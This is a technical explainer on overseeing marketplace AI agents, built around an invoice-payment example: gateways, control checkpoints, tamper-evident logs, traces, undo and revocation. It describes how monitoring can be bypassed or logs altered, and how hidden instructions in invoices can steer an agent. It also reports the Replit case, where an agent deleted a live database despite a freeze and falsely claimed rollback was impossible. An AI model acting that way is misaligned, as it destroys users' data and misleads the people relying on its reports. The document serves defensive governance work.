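Few tools could take part in such a scheme now. In April 2026 Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against repeated messages. These servers may still restrict access with a password or an access key, but buyers can't rely on the tools to distinguish one run from another, so the gateway has to do it.

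When no user is present, for example because the agent starts on a schedule at night, the credential should name the schedule and the employee who set it up. Colon similarly recommends that logs show whether an action began with a user, an agent acting for a user or an automated workflow.

### The checkpoints in the Agent Control Specification

A gateway for tool calls doesn't see everything that can go wrong. It won't notice, for example, that the agent has told a clerk about a draft that doesn't exist. The Agent Control Specification (ACS), which Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) announced in June together with ASSERT, covers more of the agent's work. It is an open specification for placing checks at five points:

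| Checkpoint | What it covers | A possible check on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's request | Refuse requests from outside the finance department |
| Language model | What goes into the model and what comes out | Look for hidden instructions in an invoice before the model reads it |
| State | What the agent has done and read so far | Block drafts after the agent has read an invoice that looks forged |
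| Tool execution | Calls to tools and their results | Refuse a draft above €5,000 |
| Output | The final reply | Hold back a message that mentions a draft nobody can find |

The project has since changed this list, and its documentation, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, now has eight checkpoints: before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, one for the input, one for the output, and new ones at the start and end of a session. State no longer has its own checkpoint. Instead, the software that runs the agent sends ACS a snapshot of the session with every check. The snapshot can include earlier tool calls and approvals.

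The snapshot is useful because the same action can be safe at one time and dangerous at another. Microsoft gives the example of an access token for Slack, a workplace chat service. An agent can safely use the token to post a meeting summary, but not after reading a confidential document. An ordinary permission check would have the same result both times.

At each point, ACS applies a written policy to the snapshot and returns one of five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate or transform. "Escalate" sends the action to an approver, or blocks it if there is no approval system. "Transform" alters the content, for instance by blacking out account numbers in a reply. If ACS itself has an error, it returns "deny".

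That last rule doesn't protect a buyer against gaps in the policy. A sample policy from Microsoft for an email agent allows everything by default and then blocks messages to external recipients, so harmful actions that the policy's writer didn't foresee are allowed. A policy for a payment agent should deny by default and list what it allows.

Microsoft also describes ACS as deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same verdict. But those inputs can include a language model's assessment, which may differ from one check to the next. Limits on amounts should therefore be plain numerical rules.

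A bigger limitation is that ACS only returns verdicts. The software that runs the agent has to supply the snapshot and enforce the verdict. For a hosted agent, that software belongs to the publisher, who could leave a tool call out of the snapshot or ignore a "deny". ACS protects the buyer from a dishonest publisher only if the buyer's own gateway requests the verdict and enforces it.

According to the software's PyPI page, its ready-made guard for MCP servers checks tool calls but not the other ways a server can supply material to an agent, such as documents and prompts. Checking those requires extra code, and the guard blocks the unsupported methods it recognises. ACS is still in public preview, so details may change.

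### The record of the draft

The gateway's provenance record for the €3,180 draft could look like this, again with shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "record": 1842,
  "time": "2026-12-04T09:14:07Z",
  "agent": "com.example/invoice-agent",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "manifest": "sha256:6d20...",
  "run": "7f3c",
  "user": "a.keller",
  "authority": "token a91e: payments.draft, valid 09:10 to 09:25",
  "tool": "payments.draft 4.0.2",
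  "input": "sha256:c417...",
  "output": "sha256:08be...",
  "decision": "allow, under policy 12",
  "previous": "sha256:3fa9...",
  "signature": "gateway-2: 91d7..."
}
```

An auditor can use the manifest's hash to find the exact declaration in force that morning. The "authority" field shows what permission the agent had at the time, in case somebody later changes the clerk's rights. The policy number identifies the buyer's rules in force then. The "input" hash covers the full text of the tool call, and the "output" hash covers the accounting system's reply.

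The gateway should write a short entry before it forwards the call and complete the record when the reply arrives. If it wrote nothing until the reply, a crash before then could leave a draft in the accounting system with no trace in the log. It should also record refused calls, because an agent that tries to open the payroll mailbox 30 times in a night needs attention even if every attempt fails.

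### What a chain of hashes can and cannot expose

The "previous" field holds the hash of the record before it. If *R<sub>i</sub>* is record number *i*, its hash is

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(R_i), \quad \text{where } R_i \text{ includes } h_{i-1}$$

Suppose an employee wants to blame a colleague for the draft and changes the username in record 1842:

| Record | "Previous" field | Its hash before the edit | Its hash after the edit |
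|---|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 77b0... | 3fa9... | 3fa9... |
| 1842 | 3fa9... | e5c2... | 40d8... |
| 1843 | e5c2... | 19fa... | 19fa... |

Record 1843 still contains e5c2, which no longer matches the hash of record 1842. To hide the change, the employee would have to rewrite record 1843 and every later one, and sign them all again with the gateway's private key.

Someone who has that key and controls every copy of the log can do that. They can also delete the newest records, since nothing after them would show a mismatch. The remedy is to give the latest hash to an outsider regularly. If the gateway sends it to the marketplace every hour, the employee can secretly alter only the records from the past hour.

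A hash chain can't reveal an action that was never logged. Suppose an administrator gives the agent a direct login to the accounting system because the gateway is slow. Drafts that the agent makes with this login don't appear in the gateway's log, and the chain still passes every check. An auditor can find them only by comparing the log with an independent source. If the accounting system shows 41 drafts by the agent for Friday and the gateway's log has 40, somebody has to explain the missing one. This comparison is easy and probably the best single test of whether a log is complete.

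### Zhou's interaction ledger and its cost

Zhou proposes a chain of this kind for systems with several agents. Each record identifies a sender and a receiver and includes hashes of their certificates, the input and the output. It also holds the model version, the hash of the tool set and the random seed, which helps to repeat the model's output. The sender and receiver both sign the record, so if the payment later turns out to be wrong, neither the agent's publisher nor the accounting company can claim that the amount sent was different. However, Zhou's formal definition of a record lists only one signature, so anyone who builds the ledger will need to add a field for the second.

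The ledger stores hashes instead of content, so an investigation also needs the original files. Suppose the paper supplier complains that the €3,180 went to a stranger. The investigator finds the records for that run, checks their signatures and hashes, and asks the buyer for the invoice and the tool call. If the files match the recorded hashes, they are genuine copies of what the agent received and sent. The investigator also confirms that the agent's certificate was valid that morning and, if the model is repeatable enough, reruns it on the same input. If the invoice already contained the stranger's account number, the agent copied a forgery, but if it had the right number, the error arose in the agent.

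In Zhou's benchmark, adding a record took 0.45 milliseconds. In a trial with five agents and real model calls, it took 1.3 milliseconds. A run with seven records lasted about a minute, and all the security checks and records together added about 10 milliseconds, less than 0.02% of the running time. Each record took up about 250 bytes, and checking a log of 100,000 records took 3.5 seconds.

At those rates, recording the invoice agent's actions takes very little storage or computing time. If it handles 2,000 invoices a month and makes ten tool calls for each, a year's records would fill about 60 megabytes, and an auditor could check the whole chain in under ten seconds. Storing the invoices and other content would take far more space.

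Zhou assumes that whoever runs the ledger won't omit or reorder records. This is a large assumption, because one missing record breaks the trail for every later agent. Zhou suggests several ways to rely less on one operator, such as requiring several operators to agree on each entry or letting independent monitors watch a public log. For a single finance department, an hourly hash and a regular comparison with the accounting system are simpler.

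### Traces and the OpenTelemetry conventions

A provenance record covers a single action, while a trace shows the whole run, including the model calls between actions. Developers use traces to find out why an agent failed or became slow. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for them. It divides a trace into spans, each of which describes one operation and points to the operation that started it. The invoice agent's trace would have a span for the whole run and, inside it, a span for each model call and tool call.

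OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard names for the fields in these spans, so that different products can read each other's traces. The fields include the agent's identifier, name and version, where available. One field records the model the agent requested, and another records the model that produced the response. A difference between the two can reveal an undisclosed change of model, if the provider reports the model's name truthfully. A marketplace would have to add its own fields for the manifest's hash and the clerk's authority.

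The conventions aren't stable yet. OpenTelemetry gives them the status "Development", and in May Greptime (2026) found no public timetable for a stable version. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a monitor looking for the old name would have found nothing in new traces. A marketplace that asks publishers for traces should therefore specify which version of the conventions to use.

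A marketplace operator could use a program called Weaver to check automatically whether traces from newly submitted agents follow OpenTelemetry's conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a similar use in a trial where AI agents write the code that produces traces. Weaver compares the results with the conventions, and engineers review the code.

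Traces are weaker evidence than signed records. Zhou examined 10,796 OpenTelemetry traces from an AI research assistant under simulated attack and found that anyone with access to the storage could change, delete or reorder the spans unnoticed. Zhou also criticises OpenTelemetry because the traces stored the full text of inputs and outputs, but its current conventions leave out messages and instructions unless the developer chooses to include them. A buyer can get the benefits of both traces and signed records by putting the trace's identifier in each signed record.

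### Microsoft's rule for Agent 365

Microsoft's marketplace policy allows agents "extended for Agent 365" to be listed only if that system can observe them and they carry a label that says so. Microsoft (2026) designed Agent 365 to cover agents from partner companies as well as its own. The system monitors each agent's identity, tool use and exchanges with models, and passes signs of misuse to Microsoft's security software.

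The rule is a good minimum, because a buyer can tell from the label, before installing an agent, that it can be monitored. But the rule doesn't apply to every agent on the marketplace, and Microsoft leaves it to developers to build the monitoring into their agents. If a publisher's code fails to report a tool call, the buyer may not learn of it from Agent 365. An operator can test for this by running the agent behind a gateway and comparing the gateway's log with Agent 365's.

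### Why the agent's own explanation is weaker evidence

A clerk who doubts a draft will probably ask the agent to explain it. The agent might reply, "I matched the invoice to purchase order 4471." The model generates this reply the same way it generates any other text, so the reply may be accurate, or it may just be a plausible account of what an invoice agent would normally do. If the gateway's log shows that the agent never opened a purchase order during that run, the explanation is wrong.

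The gateway's record is better evidence than a log the agent keeps of its own actions, because a separate program writes it at the time of the call and the model can't edit it. Sharif points out that somebody could modify the agent to write whatever entries suit its operator. Even if nobody has modified the agent, a hidden instruction in an invoice could influence what the model writes about its work.

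The gateway can't show why the model chose to make a call, so the agent's explanation is still useful as a lead. If the agent mentions an "updated bank account", the investigator knows to look for that phrase in the invoice. But a fluent answer may lead the investigator to stop too early. Colon warns publishers that people tend to trust an AI system's output because it sounds confident, and an explanation from the same system can make this worse.

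### Who keeps the records, and what they contain

Each party sees a different part of the agent's work and has different reasons to be careful with the log:

| Keeper | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Can see the model calls and instructions | May want to hide its own mistakes; collects many customers' data |
| Buyer | Can see every tool call and compare it with the accounts | Sees little of what happens inside a hosted agent; its own staff may alter records |
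| Marketplace | Can spot the same fault at several buyers | Becomes a store of thousands of companies' secrets |

For the invoice agent, the buyer should keep the gateway's records and the documents behind them, and the publisher should keep the traces. The marketplace needs only the hourly hash and a few totals, such as the number of drafts and refusals for each version. This largely fits Colon's division of duties, in which the publisher builds tools for collecting evidence into the product and the customer sets them up and runs them.

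Some companies save space by keeping only a sample of their logs, which works for judging general quality but not for tracing particular mistakes. If a buyer kept a random 5% of records and the agent made three bad drafts, there would be only about a 14% chance that the log contained any of them. The buyer should record every action that changes something or reads sensitive data, but can sample the model's longer texts, which take up most of the space.

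The gateway could store the full content of each call or only its hash. Storing the content makes incidents easier to investigate, but it puts account numbers and suppliers' details in the log. By default, ACS leaves prompts, tool arguments and model output out of its logs and keeps fields such as the verdict, reason code and policy identifier. These fields are enough to count refusals, but not to find out which bank account was in a draft.

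If content is predictable, someone can work it out from its hash by hashing every possibility and looking for a match. Suppose a hash covers only a supplier's bank account and an amount. With 300 suppliers and every amount up to €5,000 in cents, there are 150 million combinations, and an ordinary computer could try them all in minutes. The gateway should add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and store that value with the content.

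This also lets the buyer delete personal data without breaking the chain. After a set period, the buyer erases the invoice, the text of the call and the random value. The record and its hash remain, so the chain still passes its checks, but nobody can work out the content by guessing. The right period depends on how late a problem might surface. If suppliers usually complain about missing payments within two months, deleting the content after 30 days would destroy the evidence before anyone needed it. The law may also require a company to keep some records for longer.

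A trace can also reveal the agent's instructions, which many publishers want to keep secret. Colon advises publishers to explain an agent's purpose and limits to customers without exposing proprietary prompts. This explanation should be enough for everyday use. In a dispute over a payment, the publisher can show the instructions to an independent auditor, who compares the hash of the instructions with the one in the signed manifest.

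## Undoing actions and withdrawing an agent

With the gateway's records, a buyer can list every payment draft a faulty agent made, but somebody still has to deal with the drafts. Suppose the invoice firm releases version 1.5.0 on a Monday, and it mistakes credit notes for invoices. A credit note records money that a supplier owes the buyer, so the agent drafts payments in the wrong direction. The gateway allows them because the amounts are small and the bank accounts are on file. By Wednesday the agent has made 40 of these drafts, and accountants have released 12.

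The buyer and the marketplace now have three separate jobs, and people call at least two of them "rollback":

| Operation | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring version 1.4.0 | The agent handles new credit notes correctly | 28 wrong drafts and 12 wrong payments |
| Reversing the actions | Staff delete the drafts and recover the money | Version 1.5.0, which goes on making mistakes |
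| Revoking version 1.5.0 everywhere | Other buyers' systems stop accepting it | The drafts and payments, and no working agent |

The buyer should first revoke the agent's permission to draft payments. If a clerk deletes the incorrect drafts while version 1.5.0 is still running, the agent may find the same credit notes and draft the payments again.

### Which actions anyone can undo

How to prepare for a mistake depends on the action:

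| Kind of action | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing a file | A snapshot (a saved copy of the earlier state) |
| Compensable | Paying an invoice | A compensating action, such as obtaining a refund |
| Irreversible | Sending a message, leaking data | A delay or a person's approval beforehand |

A refunded payment is compensable rather than fully reversible, because the buyer goes without the money for some days and may lose a fee. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions this way when writing the policy, and requiring explicit authorisation for any action that cannot be compensated for.

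*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for calling an action restorable. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever acted must have the authority to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen or used the change. Creating a draft invoice fails the second condition because the invoice agent's manifest lets it create drafts but not delete them. The buyer has to give a clerk or the gateway the right to delete them.

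Their full scheme has five classes. It adds one for actions that change nothing and one for actions that are hard to recover from, for instance because an outside party has to help. They labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and put 115 of the 203 tools that change something in the irreversible class. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter, so an operator should check the list before using it.

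MCP already lets a tool's developer add hints stating whether the tool only reads data or may destroy it, but it has no hint for compensable actions. For 61 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, relying on these hints would have changed whether a person had to approve the call.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on the circumstances, so a single label for "close tab" will be wrong in some cases. In the same study, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from an ordinary text box when the researchers reopened a closed tab, but Safari didn't. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a rich-text editor.

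Leaks are the hardest case because an agent can send data out just by fetching a web page whose URL contains it. Waghmare and Sufi tried a rule that requires approval whenever an agent has read data and then contacts an address not on an approved list. On recorded runs, it would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule that requires approval before every change would have stopped 18. Either rule would have interrupted each harmless run about 1.6 times on average.

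The buyer could hold the agent's outgoing emails for 30 minutes without interrupting anyone, but this helps only if a person or a program checks them in that time.

### Snapshots and later work

According to *DeltaBox* (2026), a snapshot of a file system takes 10 to 100 milliseconds, and a snapshot of a whole virtual machine takes 0.2 to 2 seconds. Restoring only the files can cause problems, because a running program may still hold data in memory that is no longer on the disk.

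Restoring a snapshot can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the original. This erased the later edit in all eight trials. A merge that removed only the agent's change worked when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

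In the invoice agent's case, restoring the accounting system to Monday's snapshot would be a serious mistake. It would remove the 40 wrong drafts, but also every correct entry since Monday. The 12 payments would disappear from the books even though the money had left the bank.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's AI coding agent when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). A freeze intended to prevent any changes was in place, but it evidently didn't remove the agent's access to the database.

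In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin says the agent then told him a rollback was impossible and claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, which may only mean that Lemkin started it by hand.

The rollback documentation quoted by The Stack says that the function covers database changes, so the correct answer was available. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statement if he had known this. A user who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the data, or overwritten the copy needed to restore it. It would be just as harmful for an agent to report a successful restore that never happened.

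A buyer should therefore read the documentation on restoring data, practise a restore before an emergency, and keep a backup that the agent's login can't delete. According to the documentation, a rollback also reverts the conversation with the AI, so anyone who wants to investigate should save a copy of it first.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is probably the most useful, because it stops the agent from reaching the live database and deleting it.

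### How a saga undoes a payment

Databases group changes into transactions, which either take effect completely or not at all. A long transaction can block everyone else who needs the same data. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a job into a series of short transactions, each with a compensating transaction that cancels its effect. If the steps are *T*<sub>1</sub> to *T<sub>n</sub>* and their compensations are *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the system guarantees one of two outcomes:

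$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1$$

Either the whole job succeeds, or the system compensates for the finished steps in reverse order. The €3,180 payment to the paper supplier could be a saga with four steps:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gateway counts €3,180 towards the daily limit | Subtract €3,180 from the total |
| 2 | The agent creates the draft | Delete the draft |
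| 3 | The accounting system marks the order as invoiced | Reopen the order |
| 4 | An accountant releases the payment | Ask the supplier for a refund |

If the bank rejects the payment at step 4, the software reopens the order, deletes the draft and corrects the total. The compensation for the total subtracts the draft's amount instead of restoring the old value, because another run may have changed the total since. The €3,180 draft raised the day's total from €15,220 to €18,400. If another run then added €900, subtracting €3,180 gives the correct total of €16,120, while restoring €15,220 would lose the €900. Garcia-Molina and Salem make the same point about the number of reserved seats on a flight.

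Compensations can fail as well. If an accountant has closed the month, the accounting system may refuse to delete the draft, and trying again will produce the same error. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having an alternative ready, which here could be an opposite entry in the new month. Otherwise a person has to step in, which they call "not an elegant solution, but … a practical one". Other work can continue in the meantime, since the saga isn't locking any data. The gateway should record which compensations succeeded, alert somebody, and not report the payment as undone.

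Another system may also have already used the result. Perhaps a forecasting program counted the draft overnight, and the treasurer moved money between accounts to cover it. Deleting the draft does not correct the forecast or reverse the transfer. Garcia-Molina and Salem state in the conference version of their paper that a saga does not notify transactions that saw a result before it was compensated for. The buyer therefore needs to know which systems read the agent's drafts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that a bad record can be traced to a limited list of things to fix. Of the 435 works in the survey, only 27 had any rollback mechanism.

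### Tests of undo tools in 2025 and 2026

Workflow products such as AWS Step Functions and Camunda can already run sagas, but a developer has to write out the steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it goes. *SagaLLM* (2025) handles this by saving the inputs, outputs and context of each step, so that the software can work out what to compensate. *POLAR* (2026) checks before a call whether other calls could reverse it. It also describes STRATUS, in which a separate undo agent keeps a stack of completed actions.

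*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source add-on that logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally compensates for the completed calls in reverse order. A tool's developer can name the compensating action in the tool's MCP description, for example "cancel flight" for "book flight". If nobody has named one, RAC uses a language model to find one.

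In their hardest test, the agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. To pass, it had to cancel the first two. Each method had three attempts with each model:

| Method | Passes with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Passes with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Agent with recovery instructions | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

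Three attempts are too few to rank the methods, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could test it. But nobody should trust any of these set-ups to clean up unsupervised after a payment agent. In a test with permanently broken machines, SagaLLM also ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations when the researchers removed its limits. A gateway should therefore cap compensations just as it caps payments.

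If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is wrong for a tool that sends email, because sending an email has an effect that can't be undone. A marketplace could require the manifest to name a compensation for every tool that changes something, or to state that none exists.

Some mistakes arise because an agent doesn't know whether an action succeeded. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 tasks in pairs of runs, one normal and one with a lost confirmation, where the server carried out the action but the agent saw an error. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the normal runs. When they succeeded in the normal run, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 47% of the time. With simple retrying, they charged the customer twice in 60% of subscription renewals and sent the money twice in 35% of wire transfers.

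Newer models did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79% of the normal runs, but with simple retrying they recovered in only 21% of the cases where they had succeeded normally.

The best remedy was an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the agent's software repeats a request. A server that recognises the label performs the action only once. When every server in the test supported these keys, the two newer models recovered in 97% of cases and caused no duplicates. When only some servers did, the recovery rate was 33%. An operator reviewing the invoice agent should therefore ask whether the accounting company's payment tool supports idempotency keys.

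Without them, the agent's software can look for an existing draft before trying again. On four of the tasks, this kind of check raised recovery after a lost confirmation from 43% to 75%. When the fault interrupted a change halfway, the check recovered only 26% of cases, and simple retrying recovered none. Sah and colleagues did not include sagas or snapshots in their comparison, so these results are more about avoiding further mistakes than about undoing earlier ones.

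### When a staged release helps

A publisher can limit the damage from a bad version by giving it to a small share of customers first. Suppose all copies of the invoice agent together perform *N* = 10,000 actions a day, spread evenly, and the new version gets a share *q* = 1/200 of its actions wrong. If a share *s* of the traffic goes to that version and the response to a fault takes *r* days, then on average

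$$\text{wait for the first fault} = \frac{1}{sNq} \text{ days}, \qquad \text{further faults during the response} = sNqr$$

| | All traffic | 5% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty actions per day | 50 | 2.5 |
| Average wait for the first one | 29 minutes | 9.6 hours |
| Further faulty actions during a two-hour response | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Faulty actions if nobody notices for ten days | 500 | 25 |

If somebody notices the first fault immediately, the staged release avoids only about four faulty actions, and the publisher learns of the problem nine hours later. If software stops the new version within a minute of the first fault, the staged release has almost no benefit.

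A staged release also does little to limit harm if the alarm triggers only after a fixed number of failures. For example, a drift monitor that triggers after ten failures will do so in about five hours at full traffic and in four days at 5%, but ten customers' payments go wrong in both cases.

The benefit is large when people are slow to notice or respond. Suppliers don't complain about credit notes that turned into payments, so the mistake with version 1.5.0 could easily go unnoticed for ten days. Limiting the release to 5% would then prevent 475 faulty actions.

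The first stage has to last long enough for the fault to appear, though. At 5% of traffic, it must run for about 29 hours to have a 95% chance of the fault occurring at least once. A fault that affects one action in 10,000 would take 20 days on average to appear, so a staged release is a poor way to find rare faults. The publisher should also make sure the first group includes customers who receive credit notes.

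### When the earlier version no longer exists

Going back to 1.4.0 is only possible if it still works. Its manifest names a model version from 14 September 2026, and once the model provider retires that model, the agent can't run, even though its files are still there. The publisher can connect 1.4.0 to a newer model, but nobody has tested that combination.

The tools may also have changed. If the accounting company has replaced version 4.0.2 of its payment tool, a gateway that compares hashes will rightly refuse the new one. Version 1.5.0 may have saved its notes in a format that 1.4.0 can't read. Returning to an old version also brings back any security flaw that the publisher has since fixed.

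Compensations can disappear in the same way. An ordinary database can undo an unfinished transaction from its log alone, but as Garcia-Molina and Salem explain, a saga also needs the program that performs each compensation. One of their solutions is to store that program in the database before the step it would undo takes effect. If the accounting company removes its function for deleting drafts, even a complete log won't be enough to undo the invoice agent's drafts.

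An operator can deal with this by regularly running the fallback version on a few test invoices and showing on the listing when it last ran successfully. Publishers should also report when the models they use will be retired. If no earlier version works, the safe fallback is for a person to match the invoices by hand, so the finance department should make sure its staff still know how to do this.

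### How revocation reaches every copy

A marketplace needs more than "listed" and "removed" to describe a version. In AgentHub, Pautsch and colleagues propose five lifecycle states, which could apply to the invoice agent like this:

| State | Example | New buyers | Existing buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Version 1.4.0 | Can install it | Can keep using it |
| Deprecated | Version 1.3.0, which the firm no longer improves | See a warning | Should plan to move |
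| Rotated | A version that the firm has signed again with a new key | Check the new key | Must replace the old key |
| Retired | Version 1.2.0, whose model is gone | Can't install it | Have to move |
| Revoked | Version 1.5.0 | Can't install it | Must stop using it |

AgentHub never offers a retired or revoked version to software looking up which version to install. It records each change in a version's state, with a time and a reason, in an append-only log, so an operator can't erase a mistaken revocation from the log.

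Changing an agent's state in one catalogue doesn't stop the copies elsewhere. After the attack on skills.sh, users still had to delete the malicious skills they had installed. Other sites may also mirror the catalogue. Pautsch and colleagues want mirrors to pass on changes within a set time, and plan to measure how long this takes. A common format for notices saves work when the same agent is on several marketplaces. Sharma and colleagues calculate that five companies would need ten arrangements to exchange notices pair by pair, but only five implementations of a shared standard.

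Delays in passing on a revocation add up. If a mirror updates every 6 hours and a buyer's gateway checks the mirror once a day, a revoked version can keep running for 30 hours. That period can span three calendar dates, so an agent with a limit of €25,000 a day could draft €75,000 of payments. The marketplace should therefore send urgent revocations directly to gateways.

An installation without a network connection receives no notices. The usual solution is to make permission expire. The marketplace signs a short statement that version 1.4.0 is still active, valid for perhaps 24 hours, and the gateway stops the agent from drafting when the gateway has no current statement. An offline copy therefore stops drafting within a day. However, a long outage at the marketplace would also stop every buyer's agent from drafting.

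Revocation shouldn't block the clean-up. If only version 1.5.0's credential can delete the wrong drafts, revoking that credential leaves them in place, so the clerk or the gateway needs a separate credential that can delete them.

### The left-pad removal

Withdrawing software abruptly can also do harm. In March 2016, after a dispute, npm's management took the package name kik from the programmer Azer Koçulu and gave it to a company that owned the trademark. Koçulu responded by deleting all 273 of his packages. One of them was left-pad, 11 lines of code that add characters to the start of a text. Thousands of projects depended on it, many without their developers' knowledge, and could no longer be built or installed.

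Another developer soon published a replacement as version 1.0.0, but many projects specifically required version 0.0.3 and still failed. npm restored the original from a backup after about two hours. Meanwhile, strangers had taken over the names of some of Koçulu's other packages. npm later stopped publishers from deleting a package more than 24 hours after its release if another project depended on it.

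The invoice agent similarly depends on a skill for Italian invoices. If the skill's author deletes it, a new installation of the agent will fail, or the agent may run without the skill and misread the invoices. A marketplace should keep its own copy of every version, reserve the names of removed products, and use the manifests to see who depends on a product before withdrawing it. A publisher who wants to leave can then retire a product with, say, 90 days' notice.

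The operator should block a malicious skill at once, without advance notice, because every hour of delay helps the attacker. It should also warn the buyers of every agent that uses the skill, but keep a copy that nobody can install, since investigators will need the files.

### Who may revoke, and how a publisher appeals

Pautsch and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to revoke an agent. It would be sensible to divide that authority according to what each party controls. The publisher can revoke its own versions, the accounting company can shut off its tool, and the buyer can stop the agent in its own systems without asking anyone. Only the marketplace operator can withdraw someone else's product from all buyers, so its power needs the most limits.

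One employee on call should be able to suspend a version immediately, because a payment agent can do a lot of damage before a committee can meet. The suspension could end after three days unless a second person confirms it. A permanent revocation should require two people. Otherwise, an attacker who steals one employee's login could permanently shut down every finance agent on the marketplace.

The operator also has to expect false reports, since a competitor could file one against the invoice agent just before the end of the financial year. Pautsch and colleagues warn against opaque takedowns. They suggest researchers study community boards for settling disputes and logs of revocation decisions that outsiders can audit. They also plan to measure how long disputes take, but don't set out an appeal procedure.

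The marketplace could start by sending the publisher a notice that identifies the version, the rule it broke, the evidence and what the publisher must do to return. For version 1.5.0, the evidence would be a few of the wrong drafts, without the buyers' names. The publisher could dispute the facts or submit a corrected version. Someone who took no part in the original decision should answer within about five working days.

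The agent should stay suspended during the appeal if it can move money or read private data. An agent that converts dates could stay available with a warning. If the publisher wins, the operator should add the correction to the log and send it to every buyer who received the original notice.

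## What a trust badge promises and who answers for it

Few buyers will read an agent's manifest, test results and revocation notices before installing it, so marketplaces summarise their checks as a badge, tier or number. These labels also affect sales. Microsoft, for example, shows its badges in store listings, search filters and the prompts that ask users to approve an app.

### Two Microsoft badges

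*Microsoft 365 Certification* (Mawani, 2025) describes three labels, one of which a company's Microsoft 365 administrators may see on an agent. "Publisher verified" means Microsoft has confirmed who the developer is. "Publisher attested" means the developer has assessed its own product, and "Microsoft 365 certified" means the product has passed an audit.

For an attestation, the developer answers questions about more than 80 security, data handling and compliance factors. Most developers can finish in an hour or less. Analysts look for problems such as broken links, but Microsoft "does not independently verify the information submitted". If the invoice firm stated that it deletes invoices after 30 days but kept them for years, this process would not reveal it. The attestation is still useful in a dispute, because the developer takes full responsibility for its answers.

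Certification is much more demanding. The publisher supplies diagrams of its systems, a justification for each permission and usually a recent penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. It then has 60 days to provide evidence for every security control that applies. Assessors examine a sample of the systems, four from any group of more than 30. They also compare the permissions the agent requests with the publisher's attestation, and they fail any agent that has more access than it needs.

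The audit covers AI in less detail. An analyst compares the publisher's answers about responsible AI with the manifest to understand what the agent does on a customer's behalf. Microsoft lists no step where somebody runs the agent repeatedly and counts its mistakes. A certified invoice agent therefore comes from a firm that patches its servers and protects its administrators' accounts, but may still match invoices badly.

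### Tiers and scores in AGTP-TRUST

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes labels that software can read. It is an Internet-Draft for AGTP, a proposed protocol for agents, and expires on 30 December 2026. Each agent gets a tier and may also get a score.

The tier describes only how well the agent's identity has been verified. Tier 1 agents have passed a cryptographic check, such as proof of control over a domain. Tier 2 agents merely claim to belong to an organisation, and Tier 3 agents are experimental. The score, from 0 to 1, is meant to reflect behaviour. A new agent should start between 0.40 and 0.60.

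| Label | Who checks | What they check | How often | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher attested | The publisher; Microsoft reviews the answers for consistency | Security, data handling and compliance | Yearly | One year after submission |
| Microsoft 365 certified | An independent assessor | Evidence of security controls, and permissions | Yearly, and after significant changes that the publisher reports | After 12 months |
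| AGTP tier | The platform that registers the agent | Identity | At registration | No fixed date |
| AGTP score | Any issuer that the reader accepts | Whatever evidence the issuer chooses | At least every five minutes for agents that make transactions | The reader decides; Hood suggests 30 seconds for payments |

Hood deliberately sets no formula for the score. It follows the example of credit bureaus, which compete to rate the same people by secret methods, leaving lenders to choose which bureau to believe. A 0.80 from one issuer may therefore mean something quite different from a 0.80 from another. Hood recommends, but does not require, that issuers publish a description of their method.

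The suggested times also conflict. If an issuer updates a score every five minutes, the score is less than 30 seconds old only a tenth of the time, so a reader that only accepts scores under 30 seconds old would reject most payments. A recent timestamp doesn't guarantee recent evidence, since an issuer can calculate a new score from last month's tests.

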